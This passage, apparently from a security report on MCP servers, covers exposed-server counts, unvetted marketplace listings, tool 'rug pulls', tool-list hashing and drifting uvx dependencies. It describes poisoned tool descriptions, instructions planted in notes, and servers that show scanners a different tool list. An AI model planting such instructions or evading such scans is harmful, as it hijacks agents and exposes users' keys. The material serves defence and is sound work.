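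Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services in late April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase may be services that were already online but hadn't yet been found. The 414 tested servers amount to about 2 percent of the later count, and they weren't a random sample.

Many servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that responded in the third round of measurements, 41.6 percent were gone in the fourth, about three days later. *Exposed by Design* interprets this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review. The servers could also have been experiments on free hosting services, and some may have come back later. Nine of the missing servers had critical ratings, so some owners may have shut down or repaired a server because of its flaws.

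A listing can stay online after its server is gone. The security company OX examined 15,465 listed servers and found that the marketplaces did no vetting, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some listings pointed to expired domains. Anyone can register an expired domain and answer the calls meant for the old server, while the unchanged original repository continues to pass its scans. Other listings connected through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet.

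### Tool lists that change after approval

Even an accurate scan describes a live server only at the moment of the scan. In a "rug pull", a server offers a harmless tool until the user approves it, then changes the description or the code. Honest servers change as well. Dubey runs a web agency that relies on MCP servers for publishing and customer support. Dubey's *MCP Servers Change Under You* (2026) describes six failures that required no attacker, including expired sign-ins, missing tools and wrong results.

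A client can detect changes to a tool list by hashing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a one-letter change produces a different one. The client stores the fingerprint of each approved tool's name, description and schema, recalculates it later, and warns if the two differ. It should put the fields into a fixed order before hashing, because otherwise a server that starts listing `description` before `name` would trigger a warning.

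*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) combines fingerprints with text rules. The scan caught all 20 poisoned tools that Alfred and Bob planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real, harmless tools. With so few harmless tools, that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 7 percent. Alfred and Bob also acknowledge that if a server was already poisoned at the first scan, the scanner would store its harmful description as the approved version.

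Their daily scan runs at four in the morning, so a server could change its tool list at five and use the new one for almost a day before the next scan. A malicious server might also detect the scanner and send it a different list. The host would be safer comparing the fingerprint each time it receives a tool list, before passing the list to the model.

The fingerprint covers only the tool list, which is identical for handlers A and B. If the operator of a remote notes server replaced handler B with handler A, the fingerprint would stay the same and the client would raise no alarm.

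### Pinned servers with new dependencies

The usual advice for a server on the user's own machine is to pin it, or name an exact version in the configuration. Pattern rules that flag unpinned packages would pass `uvx notes-server@1.4.2`. This command fixes the server's version, but the server may use dozens of other packages whose versions can still change.

James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found this in the company's lab, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. One pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

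The cause was how the launcher, uvx, installs packages. One project had a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package, but uvx ignored it and used the looser requirements in the package's own description, such as "this version or later". Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions met those requirements that day.

Caching reduced the risk of installing a hijacked package. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week and mostly reused an existing environment, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. A hijacked version of a package often stays online for only minutes or hours. If it stays up for six hours and the launcher rebuilds once every two days, the chance that a rebuild includes it is about one in eight. A launcher that fetched new packages at every start would be much more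 likely to install it.

A harmful package runs with the same rights as the server, so it could bypass handler B and read private keys even if the handler rejected every bad path. Legitimate updates can also affect security, because whether a server enforces its schema often depends on the SDK. A new SDK version could weaken or strengthen that protection without any change to the server's own code.

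The problem seems common. Corelight reviewed a non-random sample of 35 servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. One vendor is now repackaging its server, and a company that hosts an exchange for agents has added the issue to its security review.

Corelight then froze five servers. It fixed each one to a specific commit, installed it once from a lock file with fingerprints, started it directly instead of through uvx, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their package lists always matched those from installation day. Freezing kept the packages from changing, but the frozen packages may still be unsafe. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would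 have fetched that day, including some that were important for security.

The table compares what hashing the tool list and locking the dependencies do about several changes to the notes server.

| Change after the scan | Hash of the tool list | Locked dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server adds instructions to a description | detects it | no effect, because the operator controls the code |
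| A remote server replaces handler B with handler A | no effect | no effect |
| Someone publishes a hijacked version of a library that a local server uses | detects it only if the tool list changes | keep the old version in place |
| Researchers discover a flaw in a library already installed | no effect | keep the flawed version in place |
| An attacker adds instructions to a note | no effect | no effect |

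Someone therefore has to keep a frozen server up to date. Lagermann checks for known vulnerabilities every night in the servers he maintains and updates any affected server the next morning. A new lock file can bring in dozens of changed packages, so the server needs another scan before anyone relies on the old result again.
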